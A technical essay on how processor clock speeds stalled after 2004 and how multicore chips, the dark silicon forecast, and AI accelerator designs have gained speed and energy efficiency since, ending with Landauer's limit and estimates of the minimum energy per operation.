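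Intel planned to release a 4-gigahertz Pentium 4 at the end of 2004, but postponed it in July and cancelled it on 14 October, as Semiconductor Digest (2004) reported. A month later the company launched the 3.8-gigahertz model, after which its desktop clock speeds stopped rising. Gruener, in *Intel cancels top-speed Pentium 4 chip*, dated the start of the rise in clock speed to a 5-megahertz processor from 1979. Between that processor and the 3.8-gigahertz model, clock speed rose 760-fold in 25 years, doubling every 2.6 years on average.

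Four gigahertz was physically possible, since hobbyists were already running Pentium 4s at 6 gigahertz and one computer maker sold a machine with its processor overclocked to 4. In CDRinfo's *Intel kills plans for 4GHz Pentium*, the analyst Dean McCarron argued that, with dual-core chips due within months, qualifying a 4-gigahertz chip to work in all conditions would have cost Intel far more than the chip earned. The Register (2004) still expected Intel to pass 4 gigahertz in 2006, but Intel did not sell a desktop processor with a standard clock of 4 gigahertz until 2014.

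The first dual-core desktop computers with Intel processors went on sale on 18 April 2005. IBM had offered dual-core server processors since 2001. Intel's processor ran at 3.2 gigahertz and cost $999 (Intel, 2005). It was essentially two Prescotts side by side and was rated at 130 watts, more than Prescott. If power rises with the cube of clock speed, two Prescott cores slowed from 3.8 to 3.2 gigahertz should draw 137 watts, which is close to the 130-watt rating.

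Prescott's very deep pipeline probably made clock speeds stall sooner at Intel, but the voltage floor applied to every manufacturer. AnandTech argued at the time that Prescott was a failure of one design, and that single-core processors still had a future. AMD's competing Athlon 64 had much less trouble with leakage, with only about 15 percent fewer transistors. AnandTech also expected new gate insulators to contain leakage, but clock speeds did not start climbing again when those insulators arrived in 2007.

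### Why two slow cores beat one fast one

Switching power grows roughly with the cube of clock speed when voltage and clock speed change together. Two cores slowed by 20 percent therefore draw about as much power as one core at full speed and do up to 1.6 times the work.

The extra core needs extra silicon, which was still becoming available under Moore's law. Designers had been using new transistors to build larger, more elaborate cores, which look further ahead in a program for instructions to run at the same time, but the performance gains were small for the area added. Fred Pollack of Intel observed that a core's performance rises only with the square root of the area of its logic, while power rises roughly in proportion to area. Under Pollack's rule, a core with twice the logic is about 40 percent faster and draws twice the power.

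The table compares the options under these idealised rules, with the original core as 1.

| Design | Area | Power | Speed of one serial program | Total work, fully parallel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One core | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One core, voltage and clock up 20% | 1 | 1.73 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| One core with twice the logic | 2 | 2 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Two cores at full speed | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Two cores, voltage and clock down 20% | 2 | 1.02 | 0.8 | 1.6 |

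Borkar expected two smaller cores to deliver 70 to 80 percent more performance in practice, rather than the full 100 percent, compared with 40 percent more from a single large core. A chip with separate cores can also switch one off, or move work between them to spread heat.

Intel's figures for lowering clock speed were more favourable than the table's. The 2005 conference talk *Facing the Hot Chip Challenge (Again)* gives the rule of thumb that a 1 percent change in voltage and frequency changes power by 3 percent and performance by 0.66 percent. Performance changes less than frequency because the time spent waiting for memory stays much the same at any clock speed. Hardware Secrets' *IDF Spring 2006 Coverage* (2006) reports Intel's matching claim at its conference that a core slowed by 20 percent kept 87 percent of its performance at half the power, and that two such cores did 73 percent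 more work than one at full speed.

If *N* cores share a fixed power budget and power rises with the cube of speed, each core can run at *N*^(−1/3) of full speed, and together they do *N*^(2/3) times the work of one core at full speed. Eight cores at half speed, for example, would do four times the work.

But that calculation requires the voltage to halve along with the clock speed, for example from 1.2 to 0.6 volts, and near the threshold voltage a transistor's speed falls much faster than the voltage does. If the voltage could not fall, eight cores would each have to run at one eighth of full speed and would together do no more work than the original core. The savings from multicore chips therefore depended on lowering the voltage, which could not fall much further, and some researchers later forecast that multicore progress would stall as well.

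### How serial work caps the gain

Many programs contain steps that must wait for the result of an earlier step, and extra cores cannot speed those up. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, pointed out the consequence in 1967. In what became known as Amdahl's law, if a fraction *s* of a program's running time is serial and *N* equal cores share the rest perfectly, the program runs faster by a factor of

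$$\text{Speedup} = \frac{1}{s + \dfrac{1-s}{N}}$$

A program that takes 100 seconds on one core, 10 of them for serial work, takes 55 seconds on two cores, a speedup of 1.8. Eight cores take 21 seconds, a speedup of 4.7, and 64 cores take 11.4 seconds, a speedup of 8.8. Even with unlimited cores, the serial work would take 10 seconds, so the program can never run more than 10 times as fast.

Slower cores also slow the serial part. Two cores at 80 percent speed need 69 seconds for the same program, a gain of 45 percent over one fast core rather than the 60 percent they would gain on fully parallel work. If more than 60 percent of the work is serial, the two slower cores take longer than the single fast one. Serial work also favors larger cores. Under Pollack's rule, one core with twice the logic is faster than two ordinary cores at full speed whenever more than 41 percent of the work is serial.

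A faster core speeds up existing software unchanged, but programmers have to divide work among several cores themselves. AnandTech raised this objection in 2005, when most desktop programs still ran as one sequence of instructions, and expected only a small range of applications to reach Borkar's 70 to 80 percent easily. Servers were better suited to multicore chips because they handle many independent requests at once. Sun's Niagara server processor could run 32 instruction sequences at a time, but in Sun's own demonstration it was more than four times slower than an ordinary processor on a single sequence.

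Grochowski, Ronen and colleagues at Intel proposed varying the energy used per instruction according to how much parallel work the software offers. A chip would use more energy per instruction to finish serial stretches quickly, then run parallel stretches on many cores that use less. They estimated how far each of four techniques could vary this energy, and favoured combining large and small cores with adjustable voltage and frequency. Many phone and notebook processors now work this way.

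### What stalled, what slowed and what continued

Clock speed came closest to stalling. Intel's fastest desktop processor of 2024 could reach 6.2 gigahertz in short bursts, 63 percent above Prescott's 3.8 gigahertz in 2004, an average increase of 2.5 percent a year. If clock speed had kept doubling every 2.6 years, it would have passed 700 gigahertz by 2024. AI accelerators run below even the speeds that are available. The H100 runs at under 2 gigahertz, about half of Prescott's speed.

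Single-program performance kept rising, but more slowly, and the slowdown began before 2004. AnandTech cites a Swedish study that put annual growth at 58 percent from 1985 to 1996 and 41 percent from 1996 to 2004. The slowdown was sharper within the Pentium 4 line. Performance on a standard set of integer programs rose 108 percent in the two years to 2002, then 43 percent over the next two and a half years, or about 15 percent a year. Clock speed rose only 25 percent in that second period, and larger caches and better compilers contributed to the rest of the gain.

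John Hennessy and David Patterson, whose textbook is the standard reference on processor performance, later estimated that performance grew 23 percent a year from 2003 to 2011, 12 percent a year from 2011 to 2015, and 3.5 percent a year over the next few years. Clock speeds barely changed, so most of the later gains came from cores that did more work per clock cycle.

Transistor counts kept doubling, at a rate of once every 1.9 years from Prescott to Rubin, NVIDIA's 2026 chip. Prescott had 125 million transistors, the H100 of 2022 had 80 billion, and NVIDIA lists Rubin at 336 billion. Much of the growth came from using more silicon, since Prescott measured about 112 square millimetres and Rubin consists of two very large dies. Transistors per square millimetre rose more slowly, increasing about 90-fold from Prescott to the H100, or doubling every 2.8 years.

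Total throughput grew the most. A processor of Prescott's time could do about 5 billion floating-point operations per second. Rubin is rated at 4,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which is 800,000 times as many, and it uses about 20 times the power if the unofficial figure of 2,300 watts is right. The comparison overstates the gain, because 16-bit numbers are shorter than those Prescott used and because Rubin reaches that rate only on the matrix arithmetic it was built for. Neural networks consist mostly of such arithmetic, and its many multiplications can run in parallel, so Amdahl's law limits them much less than it limited desktop software.

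### Who saw it coming

Engineers had known for years that threshold voltages could not keep falling, as the 1995 guidelines by Davari, Dennard and Shahidi show. In a later review of what the industry had known, Sebastian Nickel found a similar warning in a standard textbook from the same year. The textbook said that power was fast becoming the dominant concern in CMOS design, and that this time no new technology seemed imminent.

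In a 2001 paper, Intel's Gelsinger extended the processor trends of the previous 30 years through 2008. Transistor counts and clock frequency had doubled every two years while voltage had fallen only slightly, according to a 1999 paper by Shekhar Borkar and colleagues. If these trends continued, chips would reach power levels that Gelsinger called prohibitive for any practical use. He recommended putting several processors on one chip, with larger memories beside them, and using special-purpose circuits. He also recommended multi-threading, which lets one core switch to other work while it waits for memory. He estimated that this could add over 30 percent to throughput for less than 10 percent more power.

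Yet the same paper ended with the prediction that a processor of 2010 would have a billion transistors and run at 20 to 30 gigahertz. Intel's top desktop processor that year did have about 1.2 billion transistors, across six cores, but it ran at 3.3 gigahertz. An earlier Intel forecast had been too low. In 1989 the company predicted a clock speed of over 250 megahertz for 2000, and the Pentium 4 reached 1.5 gigahertz, six times as much. Someone who remembered that forecast had reason to think that engineers would again find ways to raise clock speeds.

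Borkar came closer in a 2003 article published four months before Prescott appeared. He warned that leakage power would reach hundreds of watts in the generations after 90 nanometres if designers kept doubling the logic on each chip, and he argued for using several cores. Leakage never reached the level he projected, because manufacturers changed their materials and designers stopped lowering threshold voltages. The warning was still useful because it described what would happen without such changes.

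The industry's shared roadmaps were slower to change. In 2007, they cut expected growth in clock speed from about 17 to 8 percent a year, partly to keep chips below 200 watts.

Nickel concluded that people in the industry understood the physical limits long before they became critical, but were much less certain whether workarounds would succeed. Some of the roadmaps' figures were targets, so it is hard to tell honest misjudgements from goals the industry still held. When Nickel asked Robert Dennard about this by email, Dennard declined to separate wishful thinking from hard facts and replied that betting against Moore's law had often been "a losing game".

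## Dark silicon: the forecast that power would stop parallel chips too

With supply voltages almost fixed, a multicore chip of constant size would draw more power each time its transistor count doubled, unless part of it stayed off or ran slowly.

Dark silicon is the part of a chip that must be off at any given moment to keep the chip within its power limit. This part can change as the chip switches one unit off and another on. *Dark Silicon is Sub-Optimal and Avoidable* (Bin Sohail, Thottethodi and Vijaykumar, 2011) credits the term to Mike Muller of the chip designer ARM. Dim silicon is on, but runs well below the clock speed it could reach. *Is dark silicon useful?* (Taylor, 2012) groups the two together as silicon that cannot switch at full frequency. The difference matters for performance because a dim core still does some work.

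### How the forecast worked

In *Dark Silicon and the End of Multicore Scaling*, Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues (2011) combined three models to test whether processors in 2024 would be 32 times as fast as those of 2008. That is the speedup if performance doubles in each of five generations.

The device model forecasts clock speed, voltage and capacitance from the 45-nanometre generation of 2008 to a future 8-nanometre one, and calculates power from *CV*²*f*. It uses two sets of forecasts. In the industry's 2010 roadmap, clock speed rises 3.9-fold and the power of a given circuit falls by 88 percent. In a more conservative set, based on predictions by Intel's Shekhar Borkar, clock speed rises by only 34 percent and power falls by 78 percent. The energy of one switch is proportional to power divided by clock speed, so it falls 32-fold in the roadmap and 6-fold in the conservative set.

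The core model describes how much power a core needs for a given speed. The researchers plotted power per core against score on a standard set of programs for 20 Intel and AMD processors of the 45-nanometre generation. They fitted a curve along the edge of the plot, where no processor reached the same speed with less power. On this curve, a core that scores 10 draws 4.1 watts, one that scores 20 draws 9.6, and one that scores 30 draws 17.8. They fitted another curve for area. Earlier studies had assumed that power was proportional to area, which was no longer safe once voltages stopped falling at the old rate.

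The multicore model fills a chip with cores taken from these curves. The researchers fixed the budget at 125 watts and 111 square millimetres, which is what the four cores of a 2008 Intel processor used, leaving out its larger caches. If all cores are alike and each has speed *q*, the number that can run is

$$N = \min\left(\frac{111\ \text{mm}^2}{A(q)},\ \frac{125\ \text{W}}{P(q)}\right)$$

where *A*(*q*) and *P*(*q*) are the area and power of one core. Amdahl's law then gives the speedup for a program with a known share of parallel work, and further terms account for caches and time spent waiting for memory.

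The researchers tried 100 core designs per generation, in chips organised like ordinary processors or graphics processors. Some chips had identical cores, and others had one large core among many small ones. For each of 12 parallel test programs, the researchers added cores until they ran out of area or power, or the program stopped getting much faster. They counted any leftover area as dark.

One of their examples, a core from an Intel Core 2 Duo, shows how power replaces area as the limit. The last column applies Borkar's factors to the same core.

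| | 45 nm | 8 nm, roadmap | 8 nm, conservative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock speed (GHz) | 3.1 | 11.8 | 4.1 |
| Power per core (W) | 15.6 | 1.9 | 3.4 |
| Area per core (mm²) | 22.3 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Cores that fit in the area | 4 | 156 | 156 |
| Cores that the power can run | 8 | 67 | 36 |
| Share of usable core area left dark | 0 | 57% | 77% |

### What it predicted, and why

With the roadmap's numbers and the best design for each program, 21 percent of the chip would be dark at 22 nanometres, which was then a year away, and more than half at 8 nanometres. The average speedup by 2024 would be 7.9, about a quarter of the 32 that regular doubling would give. With Borkar's numbers, which assumed 8-nanometre chips in 2018, the average speedup would be only 3.7. Chips organised like graphics processors did worse on these programs, averaging a speedup of 2.7 even with the roadmap's numbers.

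Both power and a lack of parallel work limited the speedup. When the researchers raised the power budget to 500 watts, eight of the 12 programs still ran no more than 10 times as fast, because they had too little parallel work. When they kept the budget at 125 watts and made every program 99 percent parallel, most reached a speedup of only about 15. *Power Challenges May End the Multicore Era* (Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues, 2013), an updated version of the study, calls limited parallelism the main cause of the shortfall. The best chip in that version had 442 cores at 8 nanometres, but 35 cores were enough for 90 percent of its speedup. Some of the silicon the researchers counted as dark would therefore have been of little use even with unlimited power.

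The results were very different for ray tracing, a much more parallel program that draws images by following rays of light. The best 8-nanometre chip for it had 4,864 cores, and only 8 percent of the chip's area was dark.

Chipmakers pay for expensive new manufacturing processes by selling faster chips. Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues warned that if customers gained little from the extra transistors, Moore's law could end within three to five years, well before manufacturing reached its physical limits. In an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), *Hadi Esmaeilzadeh on Dark Silicon*, Esmaeilzadeh said he feared that computing would become like the paper towel industry, where people buy only to replace what they have used up. He acknowledged that some engineers found the forecast too pessimistic, but said preliminary measurements looked worse than his projections.

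### Slower cores instead of dark ones

Bin Sohail and colleagues objected that a chip can keep more of its cores on by slowing them all down. In the table's roadmap case, sharing 125 watts among all 156 cores would give each one 43 percent of the power it needs at full speed. If voltage could fall along with frequency, each core could run at 75 percent of full speed under the cubic law, and together they would do about 75 percent more work than the 67 cores that 125 watts can run at full speed. If only frequency could fall, each core would run at 43 percent of full speed, and all 156 would do the same total work as those 67.

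Bin Sohail and colleagues assumed the less favourable case of a fixed voltage and still found a gain for programs that spend much of their time waiting for memory. In one of their examples, a core spends 80 percent of its time waiting. Halving its clock speed doubles the computing time but leaves the waiting time unchanged, so a 100-second job takes 120 seconds. Two such cores draw about as much switching power as one at full speed and do 67 percent more work in the same time, provided that memory bandwidth grows with the number of cores.

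For memory-heavy programs at 11 nanometres, they calculated that a chip running all its cores at reduced speed would perform 81 percent better than one with some cores dark. Programs limited by arithmetic gained nothing. For business servers, where each request also has to finish quickly, a milder slowdown gave 29 percent more throughput and changed response times by no more than 10 percent.

Server processors have since developed much as they proposed. AMD's EPYC 9996, launched in July 2026, is rated at 600 watts. Its 256 cores have a base clock of 2.55 gigahertz, and a core can reach up to 4.1 gigahertz in bursts. AMD also sells a 600-watt version with 192 cores at 2.9 gigahertz. Across these two chips, power per core grows with clock speed raised to an exponent of about 2.2, which suggests that voltage still has some room to fall. If the same relation held up to 4.1 gigahertz, all 256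 cores would need roughly 1,700 watts at that speed. The 600-watt budget would cover about a third of them, so by the 2011 method of counting, the forecast that more than half the chip would be dark was about right, although AMD runs the cores at a lower clock speed rather than leaving them dark.

### The forecast against the chips of 2024 and 2026

The table compares the Intel processor that Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues used as their baseline with AMD's largest server processors. Capacity is the number of cores times the base clock speed, with the 2008 processor set to 1. The measure is crude because newer cores do more work per clock cycle and few programs can use 192 cores at once.

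| Processor | Cores | Power (W) | Base clock (GHz) | Capacity | Capacity per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Core i7-965 (2008) | 4 | 130 | 3.2 | 1 | 1 |
| AMD EPYC 9654 (2022) | 96 | 360 | 2.4 | 18 | 6.5 |
| AMD EPYC 9965 (2024) | 192 | 500 | 2.25 | 34 | 8.8 |
| AMD EPYC 9996 (2026) | 256 | 600 | 2.55 | 51 | 11 |

Capacity rose 34-fold by 2024, slightly more than the 32-fold increase the forecast had ruled out. But capacity per watt rose only 8.8-fold, close to the 7.9-fold speedup that Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues had predicted for a chip with fixed power. The close match is partly luck, because their figure also reflects how little parallel work most of the test programs had. They were still right that energy per operation would improve slowly. The energy a core uses per clock cycle fell far less than the 32-fold drop in the industry roadmap and only somewhat more than the 6-fold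 drop in Borkar's numbers.

Efficiency is still improving at about the predicted rate. On a benchmark that runs many copies of a program at once, a server with two EPYC 9965s scored 3,240, and AMD estimates 4,900 for two EPYC 9996s. The newer server would do 51 percent more work with 20 percent more power, or 26 percent more work per watt after 21 months. That is about 14 percent a year, the same as the annual speedup in the conservative forecast. Individual programs can gain much more, and Tom's Hardware's *AMD Zen 6 EPYC ‘Venice’ deep dive and benchmarking* reports improvements of up to 93 percent over the previous generation.

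The assumption that chip power would stay fixed proved wrong. Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues called 500 watts "practically unlimited" in 2013, and in 2024 AMD rated the EPYC 9965 at 500 watts. In Semiconductor Engineering's *More Options, Less Dark Silicon*, Rob Aitken of ARM recalled that the idea of dark silicon partly assumed a fixed power budget, especially for phones. But even phone chips eventually drew more power than they had 15 years earlier, partly because better batteries could supply it and larger chips could spread the heat.

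Chip area did not stay fixed either. *AMD EPYC 9654 Full Specs* lists 852 square millimetres of silicon for the 2022 processor's cores and their caches, plus a 388-square-millimetre die for input and output. AMD splits the cores among 12 small dies, so the total can exceed the largest area a chip-printing machine can expose at once. Customers have been willing to pay for the extra silicon and power, and AMD lists the EPYC 9996 at $14,904.

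The 12 test programs were also a poor guide to the work large processors would do. Cloud servers handle many unrelated jobs at once, so they can use far more cores than most single programs can. Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues acknowledged in 2013 that they had not studied servers directly, but they expected dark silicon in servers too if less than 99 percent of the work was effectively parallel. Most of the arithmetic in neural networks can run in parallel, so they resemble the ray-tracing case more than the 12 programs.

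AI chips can also sit idle because data does not arrive fast enough. Nick Ni of AMD told Semiconductor Engineering that, for this reason, a neural network often uses well under 40 percent of the hardware it runs on. He called this dark silicon too, but a larger power budget would not fix it. AMD (2026) lists rack power and memory bandwidth among the main constraints its customers face at the scale of a whole data centre.

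### Why specialised circuits use less energy

The forecast also assumed that chips would consist of general-purpose cores, which use most of their energy handling instructions. To add two numbers, such a core must read an instruction from on-chip memory, decode it, fetch the numbers, schedule the addition among other instructions and store the result. According to *Domain-Specific Hardware Accelerators*, an article in Communications of the ACM, fetching and interpreting an instruction takes 10 to 4,000 times as much energy as a simple operation such as an addition.

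Suppose handling an instruction takes 100 units of energy and an addition takes 1. A core that does one addition per instruction uses 101 units for each addition, so even an adder that used no energy would save only 1 percent. If one instruction instead starts 1,000 additions and takes no more energy to handle, each addition takes 1.1 units in total, about 1/92 as much. A circuit that can do only one task may need no instructions.

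Hardavellas (2012) cites a finding that conventional multicore processors use 157 to 707 times as much energy as custom circuits. By comparison, five generations of shrinking would have cut energy per switch by a factor of 32 even in the optimistic roadmap. But a custom circuit is useless for other work, and designing one for every program would be impractical. Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues therefore saw programmable accelerators, such as graphics processors, as a compromise between efficiency and flexibility.

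Dark silicon makes specialisation more attractive. Taylor notes that as more of a chip has to stay dark, area becomes less scarce relative to power. Designers can fill that area with many specialised circuits and switch on only those the current task needs. Aitken described this as normal practice by the time of the Semiconductor Engineering article, with chips containing several kinds of core and running different ones at different times. An AI data centre goes further: it dedicates whole chips to one kind of arithmetic and keeps them as busy as possible.

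Specialisation can remove the overhead of instructions only once, and it does not make memory faster. When arithmetic takes very little time and energy, most of the rest can go into moving data, and programmers often have to rewrite their software to move less of it. Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019), in *The Accelerator Wall*, argue that specialised chips also depend on growing transistor counts, and that their gains will shrink as those counts stagnate. So far they have kept growing, though largely because manufacturers put more silicon in each package.

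## How accelerators improved without Dennard scaling, and how much efficiency is left

NVIDIA reports that its leading chip of 2024 ran neural networks about 5,000 times as fast as its leading chip of 2012. Supply voltages barely fell in those years, so Dennard scaling explains almost none of the gain. Most of it came from simplifying the arithmetic, which designers can do only a limited number of times.

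### Where a 5,000-fold gain came from

Bill Dally, NVIDIA's chief scientist, split the gain from the K20X of 2012 to the H100 into factors in *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023). He extended the account to the B200 in *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (2024).

| Source of the gain | K20X to H100 | K20X to B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller number formats | 16 | 32 |
| Instructions that each do more arithmetic | 12.5 | 12.5 |
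| Newer manufacturing processes | 2.5 | 3 |
| Skipping multiplications by zero | 2 | 2 |
| A second die | 1 | 2 |
| All factors multiplied | 1,000 | 4,800 |

The two columns differ by a factor of about 5. Lower-precision numbers and a second die together contribute a factor of 4, and a better manufacturing process the remaining factor of 1.2.

The count overstates the newer chips' gains because it compares 32-bit operations on the K20X with 4-bit operations on the B200. It also includes multiplications by zero that the B200 skips, which make up half of its 20,000 trillion operations per second. Excluding skipped operations, the B200 is about 570 times as fast at 16 bits as the K20X was at 32 bits.

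Dally puts the gain in operations per joule at 1,250-fold, which means power rose fourfold. Adding a second die doubled the power, and the rest of the increase came from running each die at higher power.

### Smaller numbers

Halving the number of bits in a number halves the energy needed to move it. Multiplication saves even more, because a multiplier combines every bit of one number with every bit of the other, so its energy grows roughly with the square of the number of bits. In a 45-nanometre process, a 32-bit multiplication and addition together take 4.6 picojoules and the 16-bit versions take 1.5, according to figures Dally cites. Accelerators' rated speeds have usually only doubled each time the number of bits was halved.

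Four bits can represent only 16 values. NVIDIA makes this workable by giving every group of 16 numbers a shared 8-bit scale factor, which brings the average storage to 4.5 bits per number. Software also clips the few largest numbers, reducing them to a set maximum, so that the 16 values can be spaced more closely where most of the numbers are. Dally (2026), in the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, said that well-chosen clipping makes four bits almost as good as six.

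Number formats went from 32 bits to 4 in three halvings, and only two more are possible, which would bring them to a single bit. If each doubled the speed, together they would increase it by a factor of 4. Dally thinks formats can go well below four bits, but expects the next steps to be harder than the first ones. He was more pessimistic at a 2024 workshop, calling this source of gains largely exhausted, according to the National Academies' *Implications of Artificial Intelligence–Related Data Center Electricity Use and Emissions* (2025). Epoch AI wrote in November 2026 that formats had little or no room to shrink further.

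A chip could use the same number of bits more efficiently by storing the logarithm of each number. Multiplication then becomes addition, which takes much less energy, and the largest rounding error in a 4-bit format falls from 13 percent with ordinary floating-point numbers to 9 percent. Adding logarithmic numbers is harder because the chip has to convert them first, but it can postpone most of the conversion until the end of a long sum.

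Designers can also give small formats a larger share of the chip. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, calculates that Rubin does about 3.5 times as many 4-bit and 8-bit operations per second as Blackwell, the previous generation, but only 1.6 times as many 16-bit ones. Blackwell did four 4-bit operations in the time of one 16-bit operation, and Rubin does almost nine. If a multiplier's size also grows with the square of its number of bits, sixteen 4-bit multipliers fit in the space of one 16-bit multiplier. Giving small formats more of the chip could then yield less than another factor of 2, unless NVIDIA stopped supporting 16-bit arithmetic at full speed.

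### Bigger instructions, newer processes and skipped zeros

A graphics processor uses about 30 picojoules to fetch and decode an instruction and load its data, in a 45-nanometre process. In 2012 one instruction did one multiplication and one addition. At 16 bits these use 1.5 picojoules, so 95 percent of the energy would go to this overhead. In 2017 NVIDIA added matrix units, which it calls tensor cores. One matrix instruction does 128 operations, using 110 picojoules for the arithmetic and the same 30 for overhead, which cuts the total energy per operation from 16 picojoules to 1.1.

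Dally puts the overhead in current chips at about 11 percent, so removing all of it would increase operations per joule by only about 12 percent.

The spacing of the metal wires, which Dally considers the measure that matters, shrank slightly less than threefold in this period, although the number in the names of manufacturing processes fell sevenfold, from 28 to 4 nanometres. A threefold shrink cuts the energy of a switch 27-fold under full Dennard scaling, but only threefold at a fixed voltage. Dally's factor of 3, which he derived from performance per watt, matches the fixed-voltage case. Newer processes will probably keep improving efficiency, but a factor of 3 in 12 years is only 10 percent a year.

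Skipping zeros works because many of the weights in a trained network, the numbers it multiplies its inputs by, are close to zero. Developers set two of every four neighbouring weights to zero, then train the network further to recover its accuracy. Since the A100, NVIDIA's chips have been able to skip the multiplications by those zeros, which doubles their effective rate. The fixed pattern keeps the work regular, whereas an earlier research chip from Dally's group accepted zeros anywhere and spent too much energy sorting the results into place.

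Sparsity, the general name for this method, can probably still improve efficiency more than bigger instructions can. A pattern with three zeros in every four would give another factor of 2, if networks could tolerate it. Chips could also skip zeros among activations, the values that pass from one layer of a network to the next. Dally told the 2024 workshop that the next gains would come mainly from sparsity, although the National Academies proceedings add that building efficient hardware for it needs more research.

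In his 2024 talk, Dally expected better sparsity, number formats and data movement to make hardware ten times as efficient. Improving the arithmetic alone cannot achieve that. In one of NVIDIA's research accelerators, arithmetic took 47 percent of the energy, and moving data in and out of on-chip memory took most of the rest. Even if its arithmetic took no energy, that accelerator would be slightly less than twice as efficient.

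Manufacturers can make accelerators faster by using more silicon and more power, as long as they can package, power and cool them, but this does not reduce the energy each operation uses.

### The trend without smaller numbers

Epoch AI reports that the energy efficiency of leading chips, compared at 16-bit precision, has improved by 29 to 40 percent a year. This excludes the gains from moving to 8-bit or 4-bit precision.

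Dally's figures fit that range. At 16 bits and with no skipping, the B200 did 570 times as many operations as the K20X on four times the power, or about 140 times as many per joule. Dally attributes a factor of 4 to the move from 32 to 16 bits, which leaves a 36-fold gain for a fixed format, or 35 percent a year. Bigger instructions and newer processes account for a factor of 37.5, which explains nearly all of that gain. Since making instructions bigger can add little more efficiency, 16-bit efficiency should grow more slowly.

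It seems to have done so with Rubin. The table gives operations per joule when the chip doesn't skip zeros. Rubin's speeds come from NVIDIA, and Blackwell's come from Dally and SemiAnalysis. Rubin appears twice, once at the 1,800 watts given in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform in depth* and once at 2,300 watts, a later unofficial figure.

| Chip | Power (W) | 16-bit (trillions per joule) | 8-bit | 4-bit |
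|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (2022) | 700 | 1.4 | 2.9 | not supported |
| Blackwell (2024) | 1,200 | 2.1 | 4.2 | 8.3 |
| Rubin (2026) | 1,800 | 2.2 | 9.7 | 19.4 |
| Rubin (2026) | 2,300 | 1.7 | 7.6 | 15.2 |

From the H100 to Rubin, efficiency at 16 bits rose by 5 to 12 percent a year, with almost no gain since 2024. At 8 bits it rose by 28 to 36 percent a year, close to Epoch AI's trend. Developers whose networks work well with 8-bit or 4-bit numbers have seen no slowdown yet.

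Part of this slowdown is NVIDIA's choice if the company raised Rubin's power to gain speed and accepted lower efficiency. According to Epoch AI, the MTIA accelerator that Meta designed for its own data centres had already reached 2.1 trillion 16-bit operations per joule by October 2024.

### Chips that already run into their power limit

Some accelerators' arithmetic units could run faster if the chip had more power. In *Demystifying the Impact of Physical Non-Idealities on Kernel Performance*, Kuruppu, Dangi and colleagues (2026) showed this by running an attention program on four H100s in different parts of the world. Attention is the step in which a language model relates each piece of a text to the others.

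An H100 has 132 processing blocks, and in the standard program each block fetches its own copy of the data. Changing the program so that pairs of blocks shared one fetch made it run about 1.5 percent faster in one configuration and 3 percent faster in another. In the second configuration, the speedup came from a higher clock frequency. Moving less data took less power, and the chip's power controller used the freed power to raise the clock. The matrix units were already busy about 95 percent of the time before the change, and that figure did not rise.

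A 3 percent faster clock needs 9 percent more power if power rises with the cube of clock speed, or about 4 percent more if it rises as it does between NVIDIA's B100 and B200. Sharing the data therefore probably saved 4 to 9 percent of the chip's power.

Groups of four or eight blocks moved even less data and ran at a still higher clock, but throughput did not rise proportionally. NVIDIA disables defective blocks on each chip, and the remaining ones do not divide evenly into larger groups, so at most 120 of the 132 could work at once.

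The effect was much larger on Tenstorrent's Wormhole, an accelerator with 64 cores and a power limit of 85 watts per chip. When multiplying matrices at full precision, it reached the limit with 32 cores active. With all 64 active, the clock fell to 57 percent of its nominal speed, and the chip did about 31 trillion operations per second instead of the specified 64 trillion.

Twice as many cores at 57 percent of the speed can do at most 14 percent more work. Under the cubic law, each core could have kept 79 percent of its speed if voltage had fallen along with frequency, so the voltage probably fell very little. Half of this chip would be dark by the method used in the 2011 dark silicon forecast.

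Simpler arithmetic recovered most of the loss. A lower-precision setting passes each number through the multiplier once instead of several times. At that setting, the clock fell only to 86 percent, and the 64 cores did about 60 trillion operations per second.

Neither experiment shows a physical limit. Tenstorrent chose 85 watts, and a card with a larger power supply and better cooling could run the same cores faster. But at a given power, such chips can run faster only if each operation uses less energy.

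### Landauer's limit

Landauer's principle, which sets the minimum heat for erasing a bit, follows from the rule that total entropy cannot fall. Erasing a bit that could be either 0 or 1 leaves only one possible state, which lowers its entropy by *k* ln 2. The surroundings must therefore absorb at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, or 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 kelvin.

According to figures collected by Ho and colleagues, switching a logic gate in a modern processor takes between 10⁻¹⁶ and 10⁻¹³ joules. Even the lowest figure is about 35,000 times Landauer's limit.

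Part of that gap is necessary to keep random thermal motion from flipping bits. The chance that heat carries a bit over an energy barrier of height *E* is roughly *e*^(−*E*/*kT*). With a barrier of *kT* ln 2, the chance is one half, so the bit stores no information. With a barrier of 40 *kT*, the chance is 4 × 10⁻¹⁸, but an H100 with a tenth of its 80 billion transistors switching in each clock cycle would still make about 60 errors a second. At 60 *kT*, or about 87 times Landauer's limit, it would make one every three months.

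### A limit for ordinary chips

Wires need energy too, and Landauer's principle does not cover the energy of charging them. Ho and colleagues add the two together to estimate the least energy per operation, *E*, that conventional CMOS chips could reach:

$$E = Q_S N_T + C_L\, L\, N\, V^2$$

The first term is the energy of one transistor switching times the number of switches per operation. The second is the switching energy, *CV*², of all the wires that the operation charges. The table gives the range for each input.

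| Input | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch, *Q*ₛ | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ J | Landauer's limit with a margin for reliability |
| Switches per operation, *N*ₜ | 30 to 3,000 | A 4-bit multiplier with little or much supporting circuitry |
| Wire capacitance per metre, *C*ₗ | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ F | A tenth of today's value, up to today's value |
| Length of each wire, *L* | 12.5 to 190 nm | Five times the size of future transistors |
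| Wires per operation, *N* | 30 to 3,000 | One for each switch |
| Supply voltage, *V* | 0.1 to 0.6 V | Theory at the low end, an industry roadmap at the high end |

The researchers drew many random values from each range, evenly on a logarithmic scale, and calculated the efficiency for each combination. With every input at the middle of its range, transistors and wires each use about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per operation.

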